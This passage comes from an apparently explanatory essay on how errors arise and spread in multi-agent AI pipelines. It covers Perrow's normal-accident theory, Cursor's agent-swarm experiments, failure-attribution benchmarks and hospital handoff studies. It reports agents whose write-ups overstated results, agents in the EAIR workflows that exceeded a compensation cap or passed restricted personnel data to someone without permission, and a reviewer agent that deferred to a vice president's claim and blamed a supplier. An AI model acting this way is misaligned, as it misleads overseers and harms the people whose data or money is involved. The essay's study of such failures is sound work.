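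Most round trips did little harm, but a few lost 10 points or more, and these large failures caused about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs. Several clean handoffs in a sample are therefore weak evidence that the next will be clean. The chain formula assumes a constant error rate, and here it predicts more loss than the models had. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip, and at that rate only 56% would have remained after ten.

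Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations are probably harder for a later agent to notice, because an altered quantity in a recipe looks like any other quantity. Four GPT models scored another 6 points lower on average when given basic tools for handling files and running code. *DocOps* (2026), a set of 210 editing tasks for agents that work on documents in their native file formats, similarly found that performance dropped when tasks required agents to keep track of changes over many steps.

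Microsoft, which produced the study, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of the reduction.

### Reports that claim more than was done

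Sometimes the error is in an agent's account of its work. A coder might report that it has implemented and tested the refund rule when it has run only some of the tests. If the next agent receives only that report, it can't check whether the report is accurate.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found this problem in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a model-training method that would match the improvement achieved by a recent human method they had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of that improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated the results.

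Epoch's researchers could compare the write-ups with measured performance, but an agent deciding whether to build on the new method from the write-up alone could not. Epoch studied agents reporting to people, so its finding does not measure how often one agent misleads another inside a pipeline. But the text would be the same whoever reads it, and a second agent has less reason to doubt the report if it has been instructed to treat it as finished work.

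An agent can also introduce overstatement when it rewrites an honest report. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) raises the possibility that confidence builds up along a chain until a tentative claim looks settled. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested the effect of paraphrasing up to five times in a row. In scientific text, some claims ended up sounding more certain than the original and others less, and most of the change happened in the first rewrite. If this holds for agents' reports, a single handoff can turn "the fix may work for late deliveries" into "the fix works for late deliveries", and shortening the chain would not help much.

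To find the overstatement, a reviewer needs the test log or permission to rerun the tests, because comparing such a report with the specification would not reveal it.

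## Tight coupling and interactive complexity in agent pipelines

The refund mistake and the false Boeing figure each began as one wrong entry and moved downstream along a predictable path. Other failures have no single wrong entry. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults can combine in unexpected ways, and that in some systems this will eventually cause a serious accident, however careful the operators are. He also argued that extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely. If he was right and his argument applies to agents, an extra reviewer could help some pipelines and harm others.

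### Three Mile Island and the theory behind it

Perrow's central case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In outline, it went like this:

1. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance.
2. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed, and then stuck open.
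3. An indicator in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the signal to close had gone out.
4. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

None of these faults is remarkable by itself. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply Perrow's theory to AI in their essay *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* and point out that trivial faults like these are common, so in a heavily used system they will eventually occur together.

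Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, its complexity and its tight coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of his book for people who work on patient safety, defines both. A system is complex in his sense when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. Operators of a system with both properties don't have the time they need to work out what is happening.

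The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, someone at the centre should prescribe the response in advance, because there is no time to discuss it. In a complex system, the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate. Perrow thought an organisation could do either but not both at once. Rail transport is tightly coupled, but its parts affect one another in a predictable order (he called this "linear"), so central control works. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so if a professor falls ill, someone else can teach the class. Nuclear plants have both properties, which is why he considered accidents there "normal".

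Safety devices don't escape this argument, because they are also parts that can fail and interact. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Devices can also change how people behave. Perrow described ships' captains who used radar to go faster in fog and then collided anyway. (Scott Sagan later made a similar argument about backup staff and equipment.)

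Perrow distinguished these cases from component failures, in which one part breaks and the damage follows an expected path. By that standard, the refund mistake is a component failure, even though it got past every check.

### Coupling: slack, order, substitutes and time

A sequential pipeline like MetaGPT shows most of Perrow's signs of tight coupling. It has little slack, since each agent starts work as soon as its inputs arrive and debugging stops after three retries. The order is fixed because the engineer agent needs the design before it can write code.

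Agent pipelines also have few substitutes, so if the specification is wrong, the coder usually has no other one to use. A wrong specification can be worse than none. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

The comparison with a nuclear plant is weakest on time to intervene. A reactor core keeps heating up while the operators think, but a draft program doesn't get worse while it waits. The pipeline moves quickly only because a developer has set it to run unattended, and a developer can also make it pause. Bianchi and colleagues recommend such a pause for self-driving cars that take instructions through a language model, with a screen that asks the user to confirm the action.

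Many companies already limit how long agents run without human intervention. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. So how tightly an agent pipeline is coupled is largely a choice, though a pipeline that can send emails or refuse refunds without human approval is about as tightly coupled as a railway.

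### Complexity: shared parts, loops, indirect information and side effects

A straight pipeline, like a railway, is also fairly linear. An error can only move downstream, so a developer can list in advance which agents it might reach. Perrow thought central control could manage this kind of system. Singh and Pawar's gates, which compared figures with known answers at every handoff, are an example of such control working.

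Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few systems connected AI models to one another, and they classed the AI of the time as complex but not tightly coupled. They also noted that older machine translation systems had separate steps with a sanity check at each, and that both the steps and the checks disappeared when a single network took over the whole job. Role-divided pipelines bring back separate steps where developers can put checks. But each step is now a language model, whose output is hard to predict, and developers often connect the steps nonlinearly.

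The most common connection is a shared base model. If the planner, coder and reviewer all run on the same model, an ambiguous sentence may mislead all three in the same way, although nothing passes between them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse". It is one of six ways in which they expect teams of agents inside one organisation to fail, and their general warning is that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. They wrote for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, as a guide to spotting and analysing risks, so they don't estimate how often each failure happens. (How often checkers actually make the same mistakes is a separate question with its own experiments.)

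Loops add a second kind of complexity. When a reviewer sends code back, the coder may change something the tester has already approved, so a late decision can damage earlier work. Shared files create the same risk without any message between agents, because one agent's edit changes what every other agent reads.

Indirect information is common in these systems. An agent that receives only the message "all tests passed" is in much the same position as the operators who looked at the valve indicator.

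Side effects can occur even when every agent stays within its own rules. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built simulated company workflows to study them. In one workflow, five service agents deal in turn with the same customer. Each may grant compensation up to its own limit, and the company also caps the customer's total. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to meet performance targets they looked less often and paid more. This is close to a small normal accident, because individually permitted payments added up to a violation.

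Ma and colleagues ran four other workflows, and each of the five used ten model setups:

| Workflow | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents compensate one customer | The total exceeded the company's cap | 47 of 60 runs |
| A sales discount passes through several records | The final email misstated whether the discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 |
| A specialist agent answers a request for personnel or similar data | Restricted information reached someone without permission | 70 of 90 |
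| A coordinator assigns a contract review | The job went to a reviewer without the relevant policy document | 149 of 240 |
| A reviewer investigates an incident that a vice president with power over the reviewer blames on a supplier | The reviewer wrongly blamed the supplier | 24 of 120 |

In the last workflow, the reviewer wrongly blamed the supplier in only 1.7% of runs when an intern, rather than the vice president, made the same claim. The vice president's position led the reviewer to open fewer of the evidence records.

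Later stages caught very different shares of these errors. In the discount workflow, wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and 60 of these never reached the customer. In the personnel workflow, the agent that relayed answers passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures. Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to bring out these failures, so the rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in real companies. But the overspending, the misstated discounts, the disclosures and the misrouting occurred with all ten setups, and no setup was safest on every workflow.

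So I would not classify agent pipelines as a single group.

Like a railway, a straight chain of agents with unattended handoffs is tightly coupled and mostly linear. When the agents share a model, edit the same files and send work back to one another, the chain becomes more interactively complex, like a nuclear plant, and fixed checks at known points cover fewer of the possible failures.

### Cursor's browser and database

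The fullest public account of these properties in a working system comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. In early 2026 its engineer Wilson Lin had hundreds of agents build a web browser together. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Lin then divided the agents into planners, which broke the project into tasks, and workers, which each carried out one task on their own copy of the code.

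In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that when Cursor required every commit (a saved change to the shared code) to be completely correct, one typo could halt the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix it, and many of them tried to fix the same fault at once and got in one another's way. This is a clear case of tight coupling, because the rule left no slack between one agent's mistake and everyone else's work.

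Cursor then let small errors stand, expecting that another agent would soon fix them. The system reached about 1,000 commits an hour, and Lin reported that the error rate stayed "small and constant". Lin concluded that an agent should still clean up a copy of the code before release.

Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that was responsible for quality control and for merging everyone's changes, and that had become a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. As Perrow's argument about management would suggest, a single central agent couldn't keep up with so many interacting changes. But Lin reports only that the integrator slowed the work, not how many faulty changes it stopped or how many got through after its removal. The episode therefore shows that a central quality check can be slow, but not whether this one was catching errors.

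*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, describes an agent that needed a JavaScript engine other agents hadn't finished, so it brought in an existing one as a stand-in. Loosely coupled systems allow this kind of substitution. But Lin could not steer a run once it had started, only stop it.

Cursor published the code, so outsiders could check some of this. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous blogger embedding-shapes (2026) went back through about 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. One attempt produced 34 errors. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and with JavaScript switched off, so at least one version did build.

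The 100 broken commits are compatible with a constant error rate, but they make it harder to accept that the rate was "small". Nobody can test code as a whole if it doesn't compile. Allowing slack for one kind of error may therefore have hidden others, even if the number of visible errors stayed steady.

A later experiment showed that slack alone doesn't keep such a system stable. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compared the old system with a redesigned one on the task of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, or clashes between changes to the same code. The conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor paused the run. The redesigned system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

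The old system did much better with some other models, and one combination eventually passed the full test suite. Cursor had also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but left it out of the comparison because it set off runaway spirals unlike anything the other models had produced. Replacing one component changed the behaviour of the whole system in a way its designers had not foreseen, which is roughly what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

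The redesign restored central coordination in a more distributed form. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, planners recorded their decisions in shared documents, and Cursor experimented with giving reviewers different information, such as a worker's whole transcript or only the finished code. All four configurations of the new system eventually passed every test in a suite that the SQLite project wrote and the agents never saw. This is far better evidence of working software than anything published about the browser.

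Cursor's reports are much weaker evidence about why the software worked. Lin suspects that the stacked reviews contributed a lot, but reports no run without them, and Cursor changed the prompts, the merging and the file handling in the same redesign. In the browser project, the models and instructions also changed along the way. Cursor also sells agents, and it chose which runs to describe. The reports show that a strict gate on every commit can stall a large team of agents, but not that fewer gates lead to fewer errors.

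### How hard it is to find the cause

Perrow thought that operators of a complex system often cannot understand an accident while it is happening. Agent researchers roughly measure a similar difficulty with a task called failure attribution. They give a method the log of a failed run and count how often it identifies the agent and the step that caused the failure.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of root cause from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. An action in a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that action is corrected, everything before it stays the same, and the agents continue from there. The earliest decisive error counts as the root cause.

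When Who&When appeared, the best methods identified the right agent about 54% of the time and the right step about 14%. Jin and colleagues' method, from October 2026, does considerably better. It feeds the log to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's internal activity at each step. A smaller network, trained on failed and successful runs, then scores how much each step looks like a root cause. They tested the method on Who&When and three newer benchmarks (TraceElephant, AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro). The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the right step first.

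| Test set | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | 16.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, handcrafted teams | 5.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11.5% | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

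The last two rows are to some extent a different problem. For those benchmarks, Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other runs from the same benchmark, while for the first four rows they used a separate training set. The errors in Who&When Pro are also planted. According to the paper, its 12,326 failed runs come from replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting a failure. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on Who&When Pro, so its runs probably have fewer steps to choose from. A developer with an unfamiliar failure is in a position closer to the first four rows, where the best method's first choice is wrong more than half the time.

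On the Captain-Agent runs, ReCast's top five choices included the right step 78.0% of the time. A shortlist like this helps because a person could reasonably look through five steps.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, found the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar runs. Their method combines information about each step with information about the agent that took it. On test runs from the collection it had trained on, it identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, those figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. Its predictions were still useful as hints, raising the share of Who&When runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step from 22.3% to 43.5%.

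Identifying the faulty agent is easier than identifying the kind of error it made. Jiang and colleagues also used Aegis-Bench, a collection of more than 9,000 runs in which several agents may be at fault in different ways. They scored methods by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the faults and raises few false alarms. ASCon scored 86.5 out of 100 for identifying faulty agents, but 31.8 when it also had to identify each agent's kind of error.

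These figures measure Perrow's problem imperfectly. They understate it in one respect, because the methods get the complete log and know that the run failed, whereas an operator in the middle of a run has only a partial log and doesn't know whether the run will fail. They may also overstate it, because careful people can disagree about which step was to blame, and a method that picks a defensible step still scores zero if a different step was labeled.

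The compensation example shows how deep that disagreement can go. Suppose five agents each pay a customer $10 and the cap is $40. Had the first agent paid nothing, the total would have stayed within the cap, so under the rerun definition the first payment may well be the root cause. Yet the first agent broke no rule, and its payment left the customer $30 below the cap. The definition works well for a wrong entry that spreads, but badly when the fault lies in the combined effect of permitted actions.

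Ma and colleagues got better results with an auditor agent that looks for the point in the log at which a company rule stopped holding and must cite the steps that show this. It identified all 44 planted failures in a set of 100 runs. It also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure, and some of those problems may have been real. The citation requirement made its reports much easier to check. Of its 81 findings, 80 cited steps that existed in the log, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text.

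### Objections to applying Perrow

Some organisations seem to run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, which Perrow thought impossible. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied this in aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the safety record to constant training, overlapping responsibilities, and a willingness to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Their work on "high-reliability organisations" suggests that such practices can make up for a dangerous structure.

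Much of that depends on people noticing something odd and speaking up, which agents don't do dependably. In the personnel workflow, the specialist agent had a channel for asking what the requester was allowed to see, but didn't use it for that in any of the 90 runs. Developers can try to build in such habits. Cursor's workers report concerns and departures from the plan when they hand over a task. Its agents also keep a shared folder of lessons for later agents, because the models don't learn from one run to the next. Lin calls the folder promising but gives no measurements of its effect.

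Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argued that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough for two people to classify a system the same way, and that the theory explains few real accidents. He also disputed Perrow's central case, Three Mile Island, which he attributed to ordinary management failures, especially failures to pass on information.

The charge of vagueness also applies to Perrow's theory when it is used on agent pipelines. Cursor's system was loosely coupled in that it tolerated errors but tightly coupled in that nobody could steer it, and the theory has no rule for combining the two. Agent pipelines leave complete logs, so a developer can count how many agents stop when one fails, how many share a model, or how often a method finds the root cause of a failure, but nobody has yet shown that such counts predict accidents. Until someone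 does, tight coupling and interactive complexity are more useful as a list of things to look for than for predicting which pipeline will fail.

In 2009, the system safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues criticised both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. They treated safety as a control problem. In their view, accidents happen when a system's controls don't keep it within its intended limits, and designers can often add the missing control instead of accepting the accident as normal.

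The repairs in EAIR support this view. The repair to the personnel workflow passed the requester's permissions along with the request, and none of 20 new runs disclosed anything improper. Across all five workflows, the target failure occurred in 3 of 100 new runs. There is no sign that the repairs made things worse, which was Perrow's worry about safety devices. The auditor found other problems in 30 of the 97 runs without the target failure, compared with 33 of 56 comparable runs before the repairs. This method depends on someone knowing the right rule. The repairs enforced limits that the company had already written down correctly, but the same method would have enforced a wrong rule, such as "30 days from order", just as reliably.

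The strongest objection to comparing software with nuclear plants is that a developer can restore an earlier version, change one thing and run the job again, which a reactor operator cannot do. Rerunning also helps with diagnosis. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge agent that can run code and tests to determine whether a failure was caused by the agent being judged or by a defective task. Its agreement with human judgements was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How much running code helped depended on the model.

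This removes much of the time pressure in Perrow's theory, and it probably makes "inevitable" the wrong word for work that stays inside a code repository. Going back still requires a good version to return to, and embedding-shapes could not find one in about 100 commits of Cursor's browser. Someone also has to notice the problem. In the refund example every test passes, so nobody would restore an earlier version until customers complained.

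## Handoffs between people, and what carries over to agents

In the refund example, nobody learns of the mistake until customers complain. In a hospital, finding a mistake that late could mean that patients are injured, so medical researchers have studied extensively how one doctor should pass patients to the next. Their results don't necessarily hold for software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues that principles from human organisations need adapting before they suit language-model agents. It counts a principle as constructive only if a system does better with it than with a baseline, on average over a set of tasks. The hospital studies don't always meet this demanding standard.

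### The evening handoff and I-PASS

When the day shift ends, a doctor hands a list of patients to the night doctor, who usually has more patients, knows few of them and has less supervision. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) examines a simulated Friday evening handoff in Geneva, in which most of the 30 physicians passed on six patients each. The physicians conveyed about 52% of what a panel of senior doctors considered essential, and more than 60% of what they said was not on the panel's list. Supervisors did no better than residents (doctors still in specialist training), despite having an average of 6.5 more years of experience. Some of the gap may reflect the panel's preferences, since experts often disagree about what is essential.

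I-PASS gives this conversation a fixed order. Each letter stands for one element, and the patient in the last column is made up:

| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher" who may get worse | Watcher |
| **P**atient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current plan | Girl of six with pneumonia, second day of antibiotics, still on oxygen |
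| **A**ction list | Tasks, with a time and a person for each | Night doctor checks the blood result at 10 pm |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | If she needs more oxygen, order an X-ray and call the senior doctor |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and restates the main tasks | "I check her blood result at ten, and call if she needs more oxygen" |

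In the first four elements, information goes one way. The last lets the outgoing doctor hear what the colleague understood. If the colleague wrongly says the blood result is due at midnight, the outgoing doctor can correct that immediately. But if the outgoing doctor has named the wrong antibiotic, the colleague will repeat the error and neither will notice it.

Doctors rarely restate what they hear in a handoff unless they have been trained to. All 30 physicians studied in Geneva asked questions about the handoff they received, but only one summarised it, and for only one patient.

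### The nine-hospital study

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and then counted for another six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and staff accounts for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

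Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (injuries caused by errors) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The conversations took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no concurrent control group of wards that carried on as usual, so anything else that improved over the same year could have contributed to the result. The best evidence against this is that injuries not caused by errors hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions). Healthier patients or laxer reporting would probably have reduced those too. More experienced staff, however, might have reduced errors without affecting other injuries. The nurses also knew which period they were searching, and may have looked a little harder before the change than after it.

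Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals and rose slightly, but not significantly, at two others. One hospital's rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall fall would have been about 17%. Receivers restated information more often at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors did not fall significantly.

Besides the acronym, the hospitals introduced a two-hour workshop and role-play practice for residents, feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs, and a campaign with a logo and posters. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the 23% came from the format, let alone from the restatement. This makes the result hard to apply to agents, because a developer can quickly paste the five headings into a prompt but has no similarly easy way to reproduce the training and feedback.

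### Fuller handoffs, unclear benefits

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports on a version of the method adapted for surgical patients at two trauma centres. Eight of nine quality measures improved, and the handoffs were still better 18 months later. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients from before the change and the 972 from after it.

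They suggest that the study may have been too small, which is plausible, since the 2014 study had more than five times as many admissions. Readmissions also depend on many things besides handoffs. Another possible reason is that the quality measures counted whether each piece of information was present, not whether it was accurate, so a handoff with the wrong antibiotic plan would have scored as complete. MetaGPT's architect agent would also have passed a test like this, because it filled in the section for unclear points by writing that the requirement was clear to it.

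Other hospitals found it hard to get doctors to use the whole method. *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* (Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona, 2023) reports that after training on a Brazilian children's ward, doctors mentioned a contingency plan for 73% of patients, up from 16%, with no significant increase in time. Receivers rarely restated what they had heard before the training, and they did not do so more often afterward. The researchers suspect that doctors thought it a waste of time to repeat what everyone had just heard. The study could not measure medical errors, so it's unclear whether patients benefited.

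*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at an Atlanta hospital used a written handoff form only 45% of the time and stopped once the pilot ended, although 79% of survey respondents were satisfied with handoffs during the pilot. In interviews, they said they preferred the hospital's chat system, where they could get a reply, and the patient's chart, which a night doctor would have to open anyway. Some suspected that nobody on the night shift read the forms they filled in.

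The 2014 programme probably did prevent errors. The evidence that filling in the fields was what prevented them is much weaker.

### Five handovers in a row

Hospital studies mostly look at one handoff at a time, but patients who stay for a week go through many. In a 2007 simulation, Bhabra and colleagues passed information about 12 imaginary patients through five handoffs in a row. When doctors relied on speech alone, 2.5% of the facts remained. When they also took notes, 85.5% remained, and when they used a printed sheet containing all the information, 99% did.

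If every handover lost the same share of facts, about 48% would survive each one with speech alone, 97% with notes and 99.8% with the printed sheet. The 3% loss with notes would be easy to overlook in a single handover, but over five it would add up to about one fact in seven.

In Zeng's chains, the strong model copied a short brief about as reliably as the printed sheet, while the small model did somewhat worse than the doctors with notes. Forgetting is a large part of what handoff formats are meant to fix in people, and strong models have much less of that problem when they only need to copy. (They do lose and alter content when they rework long documents, as Laban and colleagues found.)

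Bhabra and colleagues counted how many facts survived the handoffs but did not test whether anyone would notice a false one, such as a wrong dose, which a printed sheet would preserve just as well as a correct one.

### When the new person finds the mistake

A handoff can also expose an error, because someone new looks at the work. Anaesthesia is a good place to study this, since anaesthetists sometimes relieve one another during an operation. The replacement comes to take over the case, so any error they find is found incidentally, unlike in medication double-checks or code review, where finding errors is the purpose.

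From the 1970s, Jeffrey Cooper's group collected anaesthetists' accounts of incidents that harmed a patient or could have done. In *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, Cooper and Kamdar (2010) write that in the group's 1982 study of relief, where one anaesthetist takes over from another, the incoming anaesthetist sometimes spotted a problem that the first had missed. In the group's earlier interviews, relief looked mostly helpful at one hospital, but at a second it caused as many incidents as it uncovered. Such accounts can show that relief both causes and uncovers incidents, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people remember some incidents better than others.

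Later studies used hospital records, which cover many more cases, but their results conflict. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* found that the risk of death or a major complication in hospital was 8% higher with each handover. *Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes* found no significant link in 140,754 anaesthetics. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* reports that, among 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario, the risk of death was higher after a handover, both at 30 days and at one year.

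*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) pooled 14 studies with more than a million patients. On average, patients with a handover had a 44% higher risk of death or complications. But the results differed between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't mean much.

Thirteen of the 14 studies are observational, so long operations may distort their results. An operation that runs long is more likely both to need a relief anaesthetist and to end badly. Most of the studies adjusted for the length of the operation and how sick the patient was, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

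The one randomised trial, by Meersch and colleagues in Germany, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,772 patients to have a complete handover or not. The odds of death, readmission or serious complications within 30 days were slightly lower with a handover (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10). Because that interval includes 1, the trial doesn't show that handovers help. It makes an increase in harm of around 44% very unlikely, but an 8% increase, as in Saager and colleagues' study, is still possible.

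According to Zou and colleagues, Terekhov's group found about 7% lower odds of death or major complications in operations where the anaesthetist took short breaks and then returned. A break brings in a second observer and lets the first anaesthetist rest, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Only the second observer has a clear counterpart in an agent pipeline.

Even that counterpart may be missing. A relief anaesthetist can check what they are told against the patient and the monitors, but a reviewer agent that receives only a specification and some code has no separate source to check them against.

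### Software teams: delay, and the price of finding errors late

Handoffs in software companies often take place between offices. In 2003, James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus compared software changes and found that work split across sites took about two and a half times as long as similar work at a single site. Much of the delay arose because cross-site changes involved more people.

Their main measure was time, so their result doesn't show that distance causes errors. In a 2009 study of Windows Vista, Christian Bird and colleagues found little difference in post-release failures between components built at one site and those built at several. For well-managed teams, the main effect of distance may be delay, some of it spent finding the right person and waiting for an answer. An agent pipeline has almost none of this delay, partly because a coder agent with a doubtful specification can carry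 on without asking, so the pipeline's speed is not evidence that its handoffs work well.

The other much-cited claim from software is that an error in requirements, like the planner's mistake about refunds, costs up to 100 times more to fix after delivery than at the start. The usual source is Barry Boehm's work from the 1970s and 1980s, but Boehm gave a much lower ratio, about five to one, for small projects.

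In 2016, Tim Menzies and colleagues examined records from 171 projects and found no consistent sign that problems took more effort to fix the later the team found them. All the projects followed the same disciplined process, with early reviews, so the result may not hold for careless teams. Boehm's highest ratios came from large projects at a time when changing finished software took far more work.

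For agents, the answer probably depends on whether one counts only the work of fixing the error or also the harm it has already done. Agents can change "order" to "delivery" in the specification, the code and the tests within minutes at any point. The fix takes more work if other features already depend on the wrong rule, and Deng and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents cope badly when the work they build on is faulty. Even a quick fix doesn't help the customers whom the program has already refused.

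### What a template would do for agents

A template helps people partly by helping them remember. In the trial *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, emergency physicians remembered 16% more key facts 15 minutes later when the handover was structured. A strong model with the message in its input doesn't need this help, and Zeng's five formats made almost no difference to one such model.

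Templates can also make the sender include information it would otherwise leave out. Ma and colleagues in effect tested this when they repaired the personnel workflow by attaching the requester's permissions to every request. The repair worked because the system already held the correct permissions and only had to pass them on. A field for doubts helps only if the sender has some, and the same is true of the concerns that Cursor's worker agents write in their handoff notes.

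A stricter format comes from MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how five agents there plan, build, review, release to a test environment and reconcile records. Every check leaves an evidence record with six fields:

- the claim, for example that the tests passed
- the item it concerns
- the exact version of that item
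- what did the checking
- the result
- the time

Work counts as complete only when every required claim has a passing record for the current version. If someone changes the code after the tests have run, the earlier pass no longer counts. In one case, a change arrived after approval, and the workflow did not accept the old test results. An agent that receives only a message that all tests passed cannot tell whether the code has changed since they ran.

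The format also separates claims that are easy to confuse. MewDesign's deployment service once accepted a request before the running program had changed. Like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, its reply did not show whether the request had been carried out. The agents now have to check the running program.

Pang and colleagues audited 26 work items. Five code changes reached a final lock before a test release, and three went ahead while two stopped. They did not compare the system with one that lacked such records, and they say they cannot show a causal benefit. In the refund example, every record would be in order, because the tests did pass on the current version of the code.

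### Restating and asking

If the coder had to restate its task to the planner before starting, it would write that customers can get a refund within 30 days of ordering. The planner would compare this with its own specification and confirm it.

Zeng's chains come close to testing this. Each agent had to write out the whole brief again, and the planted wrong name usually survived. The agents did not send their version back for confirmation, so they did only half of what I-PASS requires. Restatement protects against a receiver misunderstanding the brief, but strong models seldom misunderstand a short brief they are copying.

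It would probably work better if the coder restated the rule to the shop's owner as a specific case: a customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive, and who asks for a refund 25 days after that, gets nothing. An owner who had skimmed past the word "order" in a specification might well object to that. This takes a person's attention, which the pipeline is supposed to save, so a developer would have to decide which rules to check this way.

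Being able to ask questions helps only a receiver that notices something is missing. The Geneva physicians all asked, but Ma and colleagues' specialist agent never asked about permissions, although it could have. A developer could make a question compulsory. Cooper and Kamdar recommend that incoming anaesthetists always ask whether there is anything unusual about the patient. The coder's equivalent would be to ask whether anything is unclear, but that would not help here because "within 30 days of order" is clear. Asking where the rule comes from might work, since the planner would have to go back to the shop's sentence to answer. That requires the planner, or at least its record of the conversation, to remain available after the planner finishes its part.

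### Going back to the original

Access to the original source has the strongest support from experiments with agents, chiefly the debates run by Pitre and colleagues. In the refund example, a tester given the shop's sentence could write a test requiring a refund 35 days after the order, and the code would fail it.

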